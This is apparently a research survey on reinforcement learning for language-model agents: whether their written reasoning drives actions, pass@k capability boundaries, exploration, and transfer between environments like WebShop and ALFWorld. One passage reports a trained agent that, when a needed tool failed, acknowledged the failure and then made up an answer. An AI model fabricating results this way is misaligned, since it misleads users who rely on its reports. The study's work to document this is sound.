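When Qwen2.5-3B was trained on 40 kinds of puzzle, the causal importance of its reasoning fell on 19 of them and ended below 0.1 on 18. It rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. The score can be low even when the reasoning affects the answer, because the opening words may determine it. If $p_k$ is 0.1 for the first tenth of the text and 0.9 afterwards, the score is only about 0.05. But on the puzzles with low scores, models trained to answer directly did about as well or better, so the reasoning probably added little.

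Yu and colleagues found that a little supervised training on good reasoning before reinforcement learning raised the score. Adding a reward for reasoning that affects the answer and lets another model work it out also raised the score, without reducing accuracy.

### When actions follow the reasoning

Some agents depend heavily on what they write. Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, built a task in which an agent archives unlocked files and must leave locked ones alone. The agent is sometimes told that a file's lock has changed, but not whether the file is now locked, so it has to work that out from the history. Without reasoning, 22.8% of Qwen3-8B's attempts to move or delete a file broke the rule, compared with 1.4% to 2.3% with reasoning. Replacing the reasoning with an equal number of dots gave no benefit, so the content mattered, not just the extra computation.

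The swap test is more precise than one with random traces. It paired histories that differed only in whether one file was locked, and gave the agent the reasoning written for the other history in the pair. Qwen3-8B never moved the locked file in 114 pairs when it had its own reasoning, but moved it in 43 when given the reasoning written for the unlocked version. The swap affected Qwen3.5-9B similarly when the lock had never changed, but had little effect after a change.

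*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) interrupted gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, at many points in its reasoning and forced it to choose one of four directions in a grid. The probability of the direction it eventually took averaged 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning and 0.92 in the last quarter. When the researchers transplanted reasoning from another decision, the forced choice tended to follow the transplanted reasoning. The preferred direction typically stopped changing about halfway through, so an agent could cut much of its reasoning and still make the same choice.

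Both studies tested finished models, so they show that agents can act on their written reasoning, but not whether further training on a task makes them do so more or less.

### Which test separates the explanations?

If an agent's written reasoning gets shorter but its scores hold up, the agent may have become more concise, the task may not need written reasoning, or training may have damaged the agent's ability to reason. Two tests together would distinguish these explanations. The first makes the agent act immediately on the training task. The second uses a task known to need reasoning, such as the task with the locks, and compares how much reasoning helps the trained agent with how much it helped the base model.

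| Explanation | Success on the training task without reasoning | Benefit of reasoning on the harder task |
|---|---|---|
| More concise reasoning | Falls | Same as for the base model |
| Task doesn't need written reasoning | Unchanged | Same as for the base model |
| Damaged reasoning | Unchanged or falls | Smaller than for the base model |

Swapping the reasoning between nearly identical situations can then confirm that its content drives the action. Researchers should run the tests at several checkpoints, because how much the action depends on the reasoning may change while the score improves. *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (2026) found that models that reason in internal activations instead of text could become more accurate while responding less to edits that changed the correct answer.

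For the small Sokoban puzzles, the evidence favours the second explanation. Agents trained without reasoning did as well as agents trained with it, and the models that imitated a search program solved 74.6% of puzzles while writing only their moves. Reinforcement learning may also have damaged the agents' reasoning, but Sokoban scores can't show this if the puzzles don't require reasoning.

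## Does training add abilities or make existing ones more reliable?

An agent's success rate on single attempts can rise after training because the agent has gained new abilities or because it uses old ones more reliably. To find out which, researchers let the base model and the trained model try each task many times and compare how many tasks each one solves at least once.

### Pass@k

Making exactly $k$ attempts gives a noisy estimate of pass@k, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts. Researchers therefore make a larger number $n$, count the successes $c$, and compute

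$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the share of all possible sets of $k$ attempts that contain no success. Suppose 2 of 10 attempts succeed and $k$ is 5. There are 252 ways to pick five attempts out of ten, and 56 of them include only failures, so pass@5 is $1 - 56/252 = 0.78$. This estimator is unbiased, meaning it is right on average. Substituting the observed success rate of 0.2 for $p$ in $1-(1-p)^5$ gives 0.67, but this shortcut is too low on average.

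A benchmark score is an average over all problems. An agent that solves each problem one time in four and an agent that always solves the same quarter of the problems both have a pass@1 of 25%, but their pass@16 scores are 99% and 25%, respectively. A model's capability boundary is the set of problems it can solve at least once within a stated number of attempts.

### Base models catch up

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual problems. Most were Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and they answered single questions rather than acting as agents. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each ($k = 1$), but the base models caught up and then overtook them as the number of attempts reached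 the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and science questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at $k = 128$.

They also followed a 7-billion-parameter model through training and tested it on 821 competition problems it had not trained on:

| Training steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
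| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Success on a single attempt (pass@1) nearly tripled, while the number of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell by about 43. On the training problems, pass@1 also rose, from 9.9% to 42.5%, and the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell from 67.2% to 64.3%.

The base model solved 23 of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, at least once. The trained model solved 19, all among those 23. Yue and colleagues concluded that training makes a model more efficient at finding solutions it could already produce, and that the base model limits which problems the trained model can solve. The steering experiment described earlier, in which a few fixed directions reproduced most of the rewarded gain, fits this view.

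They tested several other explanations. Training reduces the variety of a model's output. To offset this, they raised the trained model's sampling temperature, which makes unlikely words more probable, until its entropy matched the base model's. This raised the trained model's pass@$k$ slightly, but the base model's was still higher at large $k$. Six training algorithms gave similar results. Sampling 32 responses per problem during training instead of 8 raised pass@128, but not above the base model's.

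Yue and colleagues also reported that the base model assigns quite high probability to the trained model's answers, which would mean that it could already produce them. This check used only two problems, so it is much weaker evidence than the pass@k curves.

The boundary can move when a stronger model supplies the solutions. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained to imitate reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1 beat its base model at every $k$ tested.

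### Do lucky answers count?

A model can reach the right answer by bad reasoning, and this becomes more likely with more attempts. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that made 1,024 random guesses at a problem would have a 64% chance of being right at least once.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, therefore counted an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the reasoning were correct. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with the version trained in *DAPO*, using up to 1,024 attempts per problem. An 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model judged the reasoning in each attempt several times. When only the answer had to be correct, the base model caught up, as before. When the reasoning also had to be correct, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and 2025 at every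 $k$. The gap was clearest on the 2025 problems, which are too recent to have leaked into the base model's training data.

The result didn't hold on every benchmark. On two easier ones the base model soon found correct reasoning too, and on Minerva training brought no improvement. The judge also makes mistakes. Random error is unlikely to explain the gap, because it remained whether Wen and colleagues required one favourable verdict, a majority or all of them. But the judge could still be biased towards the trained model's style of writing.

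Wen and colleagues also proved that GRPO favours correct reasoning even though the reward checks only the answer. Let $p$ be the share of attempts with correct reasoning, $\alpha$ the chance that correct reasoning leads to the right answer, $\beta$ the chance that flawed reasoning does, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the reward. For large groups, the average advantages are

$$\frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma} \text{ for correct reasoning}, \qquad \frac{-p(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma} \text{ for flawed reasoning}$$

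Suppose a model reasons correctly with probability $p = 0.2$, and that correct reasoning reaches the right answer with probability $\alpha = 0.9$ and incorrect reasoning with probability $\beta = 0.1$. The expected advantages are then +1.46 for correct reasoning and −0.36 for incorrect reasoning, so training makes correct reasoning more common. But if $p$ is zero, there is no correct reasoning to reinforce. The proof explains how training makes correct reasoning more reliable, and it is compatible with the claim that the base model could already produce it.

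Lucky guesses can't explain all of the base models' success at large $k$ either. Yue and colleagues found the same crossing curves on programming problems, where passing a full set of tests by chance is nearly impossible. They also read the base model's solutions to the AIME problems it rarely solved, and found at least one valid solution for five of the six problems they could judge clearly.

### Tasks the base model never solves

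A model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a task on which every attempt fails. This would explain why ordinary training rarely extends the boundary of what a model can do. Two possible remedies are to train for longer on suitable tasks or to give the model some training signal before it can succeed.

*ProRL*, a 2025 study of prolonged training, is the best-known example of a longer run. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports that ProRL expanded the boundary on tasks where the base model did poorly, such as certain letter-grid puzzles. More steps alone don't guarantee this, since pass@256 fell steadily over the 450 steps in Yue and colleagues' study.

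Sun and colleagues built a cleaner test, called DELTA, from families of artificial programming problems. One set is based on Manufactoria, a 2010 puzzle game in which the player builds a machine that sorts robots by the coloured tape they carry. The researchers invented a text language for the machines and wrote new puzzles, so the model could not have seen solutions during pretraining. In one family, the machine must accept any tape that contains a given colour pattern. Qwen3-4B-Instruct failed all 128 attempts at each of 100 test puzzles, so its average success rate was almost certainly below about 0.02%.

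Sun and colleagues first rewarded the model only for complete solutions, which achieved nothing, as expected. They then rewarded it for the share of tests its program passed. This also stalled, with complete solutions below 0.01%, but it gave the model a better starting point. From that point they went back to rewarding only complete solutions. The success rate stayed under 1% for about 450 steps and then climbed abruptly, and the trained model solved all 100 test puzzles.

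This is the strongest evidence that reinforcement learning can add an ability. The increase from below 0.02% to nearly 100% is far too large to be due to chance in sampling, and the test puzzles were not in the training set.

But training still worked by making some of the model's own attempts more probable. Suppose a solution needs ten correct choices and the model gets each right 30% of the time. It will then produce a complete solution in about six of every million attempts. If training with partial credit raises the rate for each choice to 80%, complete solutions appear in 11% of attempts, and training can reinforce them directly. This change can be described as a new ability, because the base model almost never produced a complete solution, or as a reweighting of old behaviour, because it already made each correct choice some of the time.

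On a harder Manufactoria family, the method raised partial credit slightly but produced no complete solutions. Practice on easier puzzles could replace partial credit, but only when those puzzles used a similar skill. Practice in matching patterns led to near-complete success on the target family, while practice of about the same difficulty in reading colours as binary numbers did not.

Sun and colleagues also tested whether a model can combine skills that it learned separately. They trained the same model to write simulations of bouncing balls, with 1,000 problems for each of six features, such as a moving box, gravity or several balls. The trained model then solved 60% to 70% of problems that combined two features it had never seen together, up from almost none. The earlier rate is an average over attempts, not pass@k with many attempts, so the base model may have been able to solve some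 of these problems occasionally. Sun and colleagues suggest that combining worked well because simulation code comes in modules that a program can merge. On problems that needed a different kind of solution, such as finding starting conditions that make the motion repeat exactly, the trained model's success rate stayed near zero.

With help from a teacher, a model can also learn to solve problems on which all its own attempts fail. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, sampled 256 attempts per problem to find the limit of what each model could solve. They picked ten problems that the model solved only after more than 32 attempts and ten that it never solved, trained it on a teacher's worked solutions to these, and continued with GRPO. They ran three rounds of this. Across five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters,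 average pass@256 on mathematics rose by 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. About 60 worked solutions were enough to make a difference, but the new material came from the teacher, not from the model's own exploration.

### Why the boundary can move either way

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, found that training sometimes added abilities and sometimes made existing ones more reliable. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT on 48,000 mathematics problems and sampled up to 1,024 answers per test problem. Most often, pass@1 rose and pass@1024 fell, especially in mathematics. But on BoxNet, a planning task the base model rarely solved, Qwen's pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and its pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. Gemma's pass@1024 on BoxNet also rose, although its pass@1 fell. Adding 5,000 programming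 problems to the training data reversed Qwen's change on a programming benchmark.

They explain these results with a model in which the language model first picks a strategy from a fixed list and then carries it out. Let $\pi_0$ be the base model's probabilities, $S$ the strategies that training favours for a new problem, and $M$ the strategies that work on it. After training, the chance of picking a working strategy is

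$$\frac{\pi_0(S \cap M)}{\pi_0(S)}$$

Training removes the strategies outside $S$ and keeps the relative frequencies of the rest. For example, suppose the base model uses strategy A 70% of the time, B 29% and C 1%, and only C works. The base model then has a 47% chance of solving the problem within 64 attempts. If earlier training kept only B and C, the probability of C rises to 1/30 and the chance of success within 64 attempts rises to 89%. If it kept only A and B, the model can no longer solve the problem.

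Changes like these affect pass@k most for problems that the model solves about once in $k$ attempts, so pass@1024 can move differently from pass@1. The proof shows that reweighting existing strategies is enough to widen or narrow the range of problems the model can solve in a given number of attempts. It can't show that training never creates a new strategy, because it assumes a fixed list of strategies.

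To look for new strategies, Cheng and colleagues had a language model sort each model's 16 answers to each of 240 questions by approach. The average number of distinct approaches per question fell from 3.24 in the base model to 2.66 in the trained model. Yet 12.7% of the trained model's answers used an approach absent from the base model's 16 answers to the same question. An approach that the base model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 answers. Many of these approaches may therefore have been rare in the base model rather than new.

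### Agents and the number of rounds

Giving an agent more attempts does not always make up for too little interaction within each one. To find the nationality of a film's director, an agent may have to look up the director's name and then search for that person. If it can search only once per attempt, more attempts will not help unless it already knows part of the answer.

Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, therefore measure PASS@(k,T), the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds when each attempt has at most $T$ rounds of interaction. If $c_T$ of $n$ such attempts succeed, the estimate is

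$$\text{PASS@}(k,T) = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c_T}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

With $T = 0$ the agent has no tools, and this is ordinary pass@k.

The experiment used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and questions from HotPotQA, a dataset in which each question requires facts from two texts. Comparison questions name both things to look up. In bridge questions, the agent must find the subject of its second search in the result of its first. For each question, a search tool returned the best match from ten paragraphs. One copy of the model was trained with GRPO on 200 questions, half of each type, and another by supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions to the same 200. Each model then made 64 attempts at each of 100 comparison questions, 100 bridge questions and, as a control, 100 mathematics problems.

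Without searching, the base model solved 3% of bridge questions within 64 attempts. One search raised this to 67% and two to 76%, and five rounds added only one more point. The table gives the bridge results with five rounds:

| Model | 1 attempt | 4 attempts | 16 attempts | 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 36.3% | 53.5% | 67.5% | 77% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 27.4% | 48.9% | 64.1% | 73% |
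| Reinforcement learning | 33.5% | 54.1% | 69.0% | 81% |

The base model was slightly ahead on single attempts, but the agent trained by reinforcement learning overtook it as the number of attempts grew, which is the reverse of what Yue and colleagues found. The trained agent solved five bridge questions that the base model never solved in 64 attempts, and failed one that the base model did solve. Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning expands what agents can do on tasks that require chained searches.

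On the comparison questions, training had a different benefit. It seems to have taught the agent to cope with a higher limit on rounds. When the limit rose from two rounds to five, the base model's success on single attempts fell from 32% to 19%, while the trained agent's fell only from 30% to 28%. This would look like a large gain to anyone who tested only with five rounds. The base model's drop also conflicts with a proof by Zhai and colleagues, which assumes that a higher limit never hurts because an agent can stop early.

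### What 64 attempts can establish

The evidence for expansion on bridge questions comes down to six questions that one model solved and the other didn't. If each of the six had been equally likely to go either way, a split of 5 to 1 or more extreme would occur 22% of the time:

$$2 \times \frac{\binom{6}{5} + \binom{6}{6}}{2^6} = \frac{14}{64} \approx 0.22$$

This is a two-sided sign test, and by the usual standard of 0.05 the result is well within what chance could produce. The mathematics problems show how much the counts can vary. Neither form of training included mathematics, yet the reinforcement learning agent gained three problems and lost three, and the fine-tuned model had a net gain of five. The same problem affects Yue and colleagues' lists of solved problems. Their AIME result, with no problems gained and four lost, has a p-value of 0.125. The evidence for a narrower boundary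 comes from their larger test sets.

Counts like these vary so much because models solve many problems so rarely that 64 attempts may or may not include a success. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a $0.99^{64} = 0.53$ chance of failing all 64 attempts. If two models both have this success rate, there is about a 50% chance that one solves the problem at least once and the other never does. Zero successes in 64 attempts only rules out success rates above about 4.6%, at 95% confidence. It takes about 300 attempts to reduce the chance of seeing no successes at a 1% success rate to 5%.

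Zhai and colleagues define the boundary as the problems an agent can solve with unlimited attempts, and say that the trained agent solved problems outside the base model's boundary "at any sampling budget". Sixty-four attempts can't show that, because a test with a limited number of attempts can only show that a model did not solve a problem within that number. With unlimited attempts, a language model would eventually solve almost any problem, since it gives almost any text some probability. Some sampling settings discard the least likely words and can make an answer impossible, but then the boundary depends partly on those settings.

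The result also depends on when training stopped. At step 850 the agent solved 78% of bridge questions within 64 attempts, only one question more than the base model, and at step 1,000 it solved 81%. A variant with an extra reward for finding new combinations of paragraphs also reached 78%, but a hardware conflict ended its training at step 700. Only one full run finished, so nobody knows how much the result would differ with another random seed.

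The trained agent's searches were slightly more varied than the base model's, averaging 45.5 different search sequences per question in 64 attempts, against 40.1. More variety can lower success on single attempts and raise it over many, which is the pattern in the table. Sampling the base model at a higher temperature might produce the same pattern without any training. Zhai and colleagues list testing this among the most important checks still to run.

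One test that would take little compute is to give the base model 1,000 new attempts at each of the five questions it seemed unable to solve. If its true success rate on a question is 0.5% or more, it has at least a 99% chance of solving that question at least once.

### What changed in the search agent?

Zhai and colleagues explain their results as training reweighting strategies the base model already had. Both the base model and the agent trained by reinforcement learning levelled off at about two rounds of search, so the trained agent didn't benefit from longer search chains. The base model could also predict the trained agent's search queries better than its reasoning about the results. On the five questions gained through training, the base model usually found the right first paragraph but then searched for the wrong thing, while the trained agent copied the needed name into its next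 search.

They also tried to separate searching from reasoning by giving one model's search results to the other. The four combinations scored between 13.0% and 14.8%, a difference of one or two questions, so this test can't show which part improved.

Cheng and colleagues prove that reweighting is compatible with an expanded boundary. But if reweighting is the whole explanation, the base model should be able to solve the five gained questions with enough attempts.

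### Reinforcement learning and fine-tuning on the same problems

The model trained with supervised fine-tuning solved three bridge questions that the base model missed and missed seven that the base model solved, a difference that could also be due to chance ($p = 0.34$). The comparison between the two training methods gives a clearer result. Of the ten questions that only one of the two trained models solved, the reinforcement learning model solved nine ($p \approx 0.02$). But this is one of several comparisons in the study, and correcting for just three of them would raise the p-value to 0.06.

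Zhai and colleagues attribute the difference to the learning signal, because both models trained on the same 200 questions. But the amount of training also differed. Fine-tuning used one worked solution per question and took about 12 minutes, while reinforcement learning generated 16 attempts at each of 1,000 steps and took about 55 hours. The worked solutions also followed a fixed template that searched for the exact titles of the right paragraphs. After training on them, the model used only 14.7 different search sequences per question, so the loss may come from the narrow set of demonstrations rather than from imitation itself.

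Other results support that reading. In Yue and colleagues' experiments, training a model to imitate DeepSeek-R1's long and varied reasoning extended the boundary of what it could solve. Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned a Gemma model and a Qwen model on solutions written by a larger Qwen model. Gemma got worse on every kind of task outside mathematics, while Qwen improved on some of them, probably because the solutions were closer to what it would have written itself. In Cheng and colleagues' theory, fine-tuning reinforces only the strategies in the demonstrations, while reinforcement learning strengthens any strategy that earns reward. A fairer test would fine-tune on several varied solutions per question, including successful attempts by the base model itself, with a similar amount of computing.

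### Exploring through strategies

Better exploration during training could help an agent find its first success on a hard task. The obvious method is to raise the sampling temperature, but this often produces trivial variety. For instance, an agent operating a phone may tap slightly different points on the same button.

Szot, Kirchhof and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration*, have the agent vary its plans instead. It works as follows:

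1. Before each action, the agent writes a short strategy in words, sampled at a high temperature.
2. It then reasons and acts on that strategy at a lower temperature, so that the action itself is careful.
3. In some attempts, the prompt includes a strategy that failed earlier on the same task and asks the agent to criticise it and try something different. In others it includes a successful strategy as inspiration.

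Experiments with strategy-guided exploration covered programming, phone control, household tasks and AppWorld. On 606 hard programming problems, Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved 69% at least once in 2,048 attempts. After training with the best existing method, it solved 64% on a single attempt. After training with strategy-guided exploration, it solved 73% on a single attempt, so at least 4% of the problems, or about 24, must be ones that the base model failed on all 2,048 attempts. On the household tasks, the trained agent's single-attempt score also exceeded the base model's score over many attempts. On phone control and AppWorld, the trained agent exceeded that score only when it was also allowed many attempts.

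These comparisons use far more attempts than the search study, but they were made on the training problems. During training, the agent could learn from earlier failures on the same problem, including the error messages from its programs, while the base model's attempts were independent. Part of the gain could therefore come from learning solutions to particular problems. On programming problems outside the training set, the agent solved 29.2% on a single attempt, compared with 22.0% after ordinary GRPO and 13.5% before training. So it learned something general, but single-attempt scores can't show whether the base model could have solved those additional problems with more attempts.

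The method also depends on what the model can already do. It helped models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, but a 0.6-billion-parameter model scored close to zero with or without it, probably because it couldn't write useful strategies or follow them. Even 2,048 attempts can miss a rare success. If the base model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts on average, it has an 81% chance of failing all 2,048. To separate learning from better search, researchers could give the untrained model the same strategy prompts, mixed temperatures and record of past failures, and as many attempts as the agent made in training. They could then count how many of the 24 problems it still fails to solve.

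## Do the gains carry over to new tasks and environments?

An agent that has learned its training tasks may still fail when something changes. The tasks may become harder within the same environment, as when a Sokoban board has more boxes. The environment itself may change, for example when its tools get new names. Or the agent may face a different environment, with different observations and actions. Trained agents often do well on harder tasks and with renamed tools. Their gains carry over much less to other environments, and training in one environment can lower their scores in others.

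### Harder tasks in the same environment

Xi and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters in five environments: WebShop, ALFWorld, SearchQA (answering questions with a search engine), TextCraft (crafting Minecraft items through text commands) and BabyAI (moving around a grid world described in text). They classified tasks as easy or hard by how well the 7-billion-parameter model did on them before training, and averaged each agent's score over eight attempts per task. The table shows the 7-billion-parameter model's scores on hard tasks.

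| Environment | Untrained | Trained on easy tasks | Trained on hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 17.4 | 77.5 | 81.4 |
| SearchQA | 10.4 | 21.1 | 27.0 |
| TextCraft | 16.0 | 47.4 | 57.3 |
| ALFWorld | 21.4 | 89.7 | 94.6 |
| BabyAI | 47.9 | 76.1 | 77.9 |

Training on easy tasks gave over 90% as much improvement as training on hard tasks did on WebShop, ALFWorld and BabyAI, and 64% as much on SearchQA.

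"Hard" here only means that the untrained model scored poorly, perhaps because it didn't know how to use the environment. It averaged 28.6 over all WebShop tasks, while the fixed rule described earlier, which buys the first search result, averaged 45.6 on a different set of requests. The untrained model may often have failed to complete any sensible purchase, and learning to complete one would help on both easy and hard tasks.

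Gains don't always carry over to tasks that need longer plans. The Sokoban agents that Wang and colleagues trained almost never solved larger puzzles, which have two boxes on an 8×8 board instead of one on a 6×6 board. However, *Connect the Dots* (2026) reports that training Qwen3-8B led to gains on larger FrozenLake maps and longer sequences of tasks.

Xi and colleagues recommend training on easy tasks before hard ones. This order gave the best overall score in five of their ten combinations of model and environment, so the advantage is not consistent.

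Training also made attempts shorter. After training on easy BabyAI tasks, the smaller model's attempts fell from 10.8 turns to 4.2 and from 625 tokens to 161. Part of this drop comes from the higher success rate, because an attempt ends when the agent finishes the task, while a failing agent can continue to the turn limit. But the number of tokens per turn also fell by about a third.

### Changed versions of the same environment

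In *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) built 12 tools for looking up places in Beijing. One takes a place's name and returns its coordinates, and another takes coordinates and returns a phone number. A question can require up to six tool calls in a row. They trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO and another by supervised fine-tuning, and then changed one feature of the test at a time.

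| Test | Base model | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 29.3% | 82.3% | 91.4% |
| Different keyword in the call format | 31.8% | 81.6% | 92.4% |
| Ticket-price tool renamed | 30.0% | 78.5% | 87.7% |
| Question worded vaguely | 20.9% | 78.3% | 74.8% |
| Irrelevant detail added to the question | 14.0% | 75.2% | 61.0% |

Renaming the tools hardly affected the agent trained by reinforcement learning, so it had not simply memorised their names. Adding irrelevant detail to the questions lowered its score by 30 points, and the fine-tuned agent did better on those questions. The agent trained by reinforcement learning still scored 47 points above the base model on them, compared with 62 points above it on the unchanged test. Most of the gain therefore carried over, which the 30-point drop alone does not show.

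Other changes affected the agents' plans. Lv and colleagues moved the task from map lookups to medical registration, with new tools but the same logical structure. The agent trained by reinforcement learning handled the change, while the fine-tuned agent did much worse. When the researchers reversed the order in which the tools depended on each other, both agents' accuracy fell sharply. The documentation gave the new order, but the agents often followed the one from training. The agent trained by reinforcement learning had also never trained on a task without a solution. When a necessary tool failed and there was no alternative, it typically acknowledged the failure and then made up an answer.

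### Different environments

To measure transfer between environments, let $S_{ij}$ be an agent's score in environment $j$ after training in environment $i$, and $S_{0j}$ the base model's score there. The held-in gain is $S_{ii} - S_{0i}$. With five environments, the held-out gain is the average change in the other four:

$$\Delta_i^{\text{out}} = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{j \neq i} (S_{ij} - S_{0j})$$

Xi and colleagues measured every combination. These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter model:

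| Trained on | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI | Held-out gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 | – |
| WebShop | 86.5 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 | +4.8 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | 46.1 | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 | +5.9 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | 80.9 | 31.5 | 78.0 | +6.7 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 92.0 | 72.9 | +3.1 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | 88.8 | −3.2 |

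Across both model sizes, held-in gains ranged from 15 to 79 points and averaged 46, while held-out gains averaged a little over 3. Of the 40 held-out scores, 28 rose and 12 fell. Some of the small changes may be noise. TextCraft has only 100 test tasks, so a score of 34% has a standard error between 1.7 points (if the eight attempts at each task are independent) and 4.7 points (if they always have the same outcome).

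The largest held-out gain was on WebShop, where the score rose from 28.6 to 47.1 after training on SearchQA. In an example that Xi and colleagues examined, the base model pasted the whole request into the search box and bought the wrong type of item, while the trained agent searched for the key details and chose correctly. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on six social tasks, such as bargaining and job interviews, and also found the clearest transfer between environments with similar patterns of interaction. Training on calendar scheduling lowered scores on some of the other tasks.

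The largest loss was also on WebShop, where training on BabyAI cut the larger model's score from 28.6 to 10.3. Xi and colleagues suggest that the agent came to depend on the list of available actions that BabyAI provides at every step. That can't be the whole explanation, because the 3-billion-parameter model trained with the same lists and its WebShop score rose from 15.3 to 28.4. The larger model also improved slightly on TextCraft and ALFWorld, which provide no list. Training on BabyAI with the list hidden would test how much the list matters.

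In *SEAL* (2026), plain reinforcement learning on one function-calling benchmark also transferred weakly, raising average scores with unfamiliar tools by about one point. Adapting the training environment along with the agent produced gains 2.2 to 4.3 times as large, but each result comes from a single run.

### Why did another study find losses?

*Paying Less Generalization Tax* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026, a different group from the Liu teams mentioned earlier) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on WebShop, Sokoban, ALFWorld and ScienceWorld. Scores in the training environment rose by 20 to 61 points, but 16 of 18 held-out scores fell, by up to 19 points. Each score was averaged over three training runs and four late checkpoints, so a single bad run is unlikely to explain the drops. Training collapse doesn't explain them either, because the agents still did well in the environment they trained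 on.

The untrained Llama model almost never succeeded on WebShop or ScienceWorld, which left no ability there to lose. Liu and colleagues therefore prepared two starting points. The first had 20 steps of reinforcement learning on WebShop. The second also had supervised fine-tuning on expert demonstrations from ScienceWorld and on the model's own attempts at ALFWorld and WebShop. Both studies tested transfer between ALFWorld and WebShop, with these changes in score:

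| Training → test | Qwen 3B | Qwen 7B | Llama, first start | Llama, second start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld → WebShop | +6.6 | +5.7 | −19.2 | −7.8 |
| WebShop → ALFWorld | +9.9 | −2.4 | −15.0 | −4.9 |

The models' different starting points probably explain part of the disagreement. The Qwen models had no special training on WebShop before they trained on ALFWorld, so any general improvement in following an environment's rules could raise their scores. The Llama models had just learned WebShop, and further training could erase what they had learned. The Qwen study therefore mostly measured how much agents gain in an unfamiliar environment, while the Llama study mostly measured how much they keep of earlier training.

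The choice of model may matter as much. Cheng and colleagues trained a Qwen3 and a Gemma-3 model on the same mathematics data, and on many tasks outside mathematics one model's scores rose while the other's fell. Neither generalisation study compared model families. Researchers could separate the explanations by running both models from both kinds of starting point on the same pair of environments.

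The two studies do agree that a large gain in the training environment says little about gains elsewhere.

### Which training environments do least harm?

Liu and colleagues ranked their four environments by how well agents trained in each one did in the others. From the second starting point, ScienceWorld came first, followed by Sokoban, WebShop and ALFWorld. Realism did not explain the order, since an abstract box puzzle did better than a simulated household. They propose two properties that might:

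- Information richness, measured as the average number of characters in a state. This was about 3,100 for Sokoban and WebShop, 2,900 for ScienceWorld and 1,600 for ALFWorld.
- Planning complexity, measured as the average number of steps in an attempt, with every failure counted as 50. This was between 42 and 44 for all the environments except WebShop, at 34.

Neither property alone reproduces the ranking, and with only four environments, many pairs of properties could fit it. Liu and colleagues describe this evidence as indicative, not conclusive.

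They then tested richness directly by adding irrelevant text, such as a remark that the wall is blue, to the agent's observations in half of the training attempts. Of 15 held-out scores, 11 improved, and the average change was about +3 points. But 14 of the 15 were still lower than before training, so the extra text reduced the losses without producing transfer. The experiment doesn't show that environments with naturally rich states are better, because random distractions may help by teaching the agent to ignore what doesn't matter. One distraction they suggest is a WebShop page on a monitor in an ALFWorld room. If the ALFWorld runs used it, WebShop was no longer fully unseen for those agents.

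Training without written reasoning often made transfer worse. After ALFWorld training from the second starting point, agents that reasoned solved 30.5% of WebShop tasks, while agents that trained and acted without reasoning solved 1.0%. The difference was much smaller in ALFWorld, at 82.5% with reasoning and 73.2% without. However, agents trained on WebShop did better on Sokoban without reasoning, from both starting points.

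Supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning helped agents keep their performance in the environments it covered. Without fine-tuning, reinforcement learning on Sokoban cut WebShop success from 34.4% to 15.0%. With it, success fell only from 38.3% to 34.0%. The effect reversed for Sokoban, which was not in the fine-tuning data. Training on ALFWorld and WebShop left the Sokoban score steady without fine-tuning but lowered it by 4 to 5 points with fine-tuning.

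### Training in several environments

Xi and colleagues also trained the 7-billion-parameter model in one environment and then in a second, for all 20 ordered pairs. Scores in the first environment fell by only 2 points on average during the second stage. The largest loss was 9 points, on TextCraft after SearchQA training. An agent trained on WebShop and then ALFWorld scored 86.0 on WebShop, down from 86.5. The Llama model that had only 20 steps of WebShop training suffered heavy losses, so agents may retain a skill better once they have learned it thoroughly.

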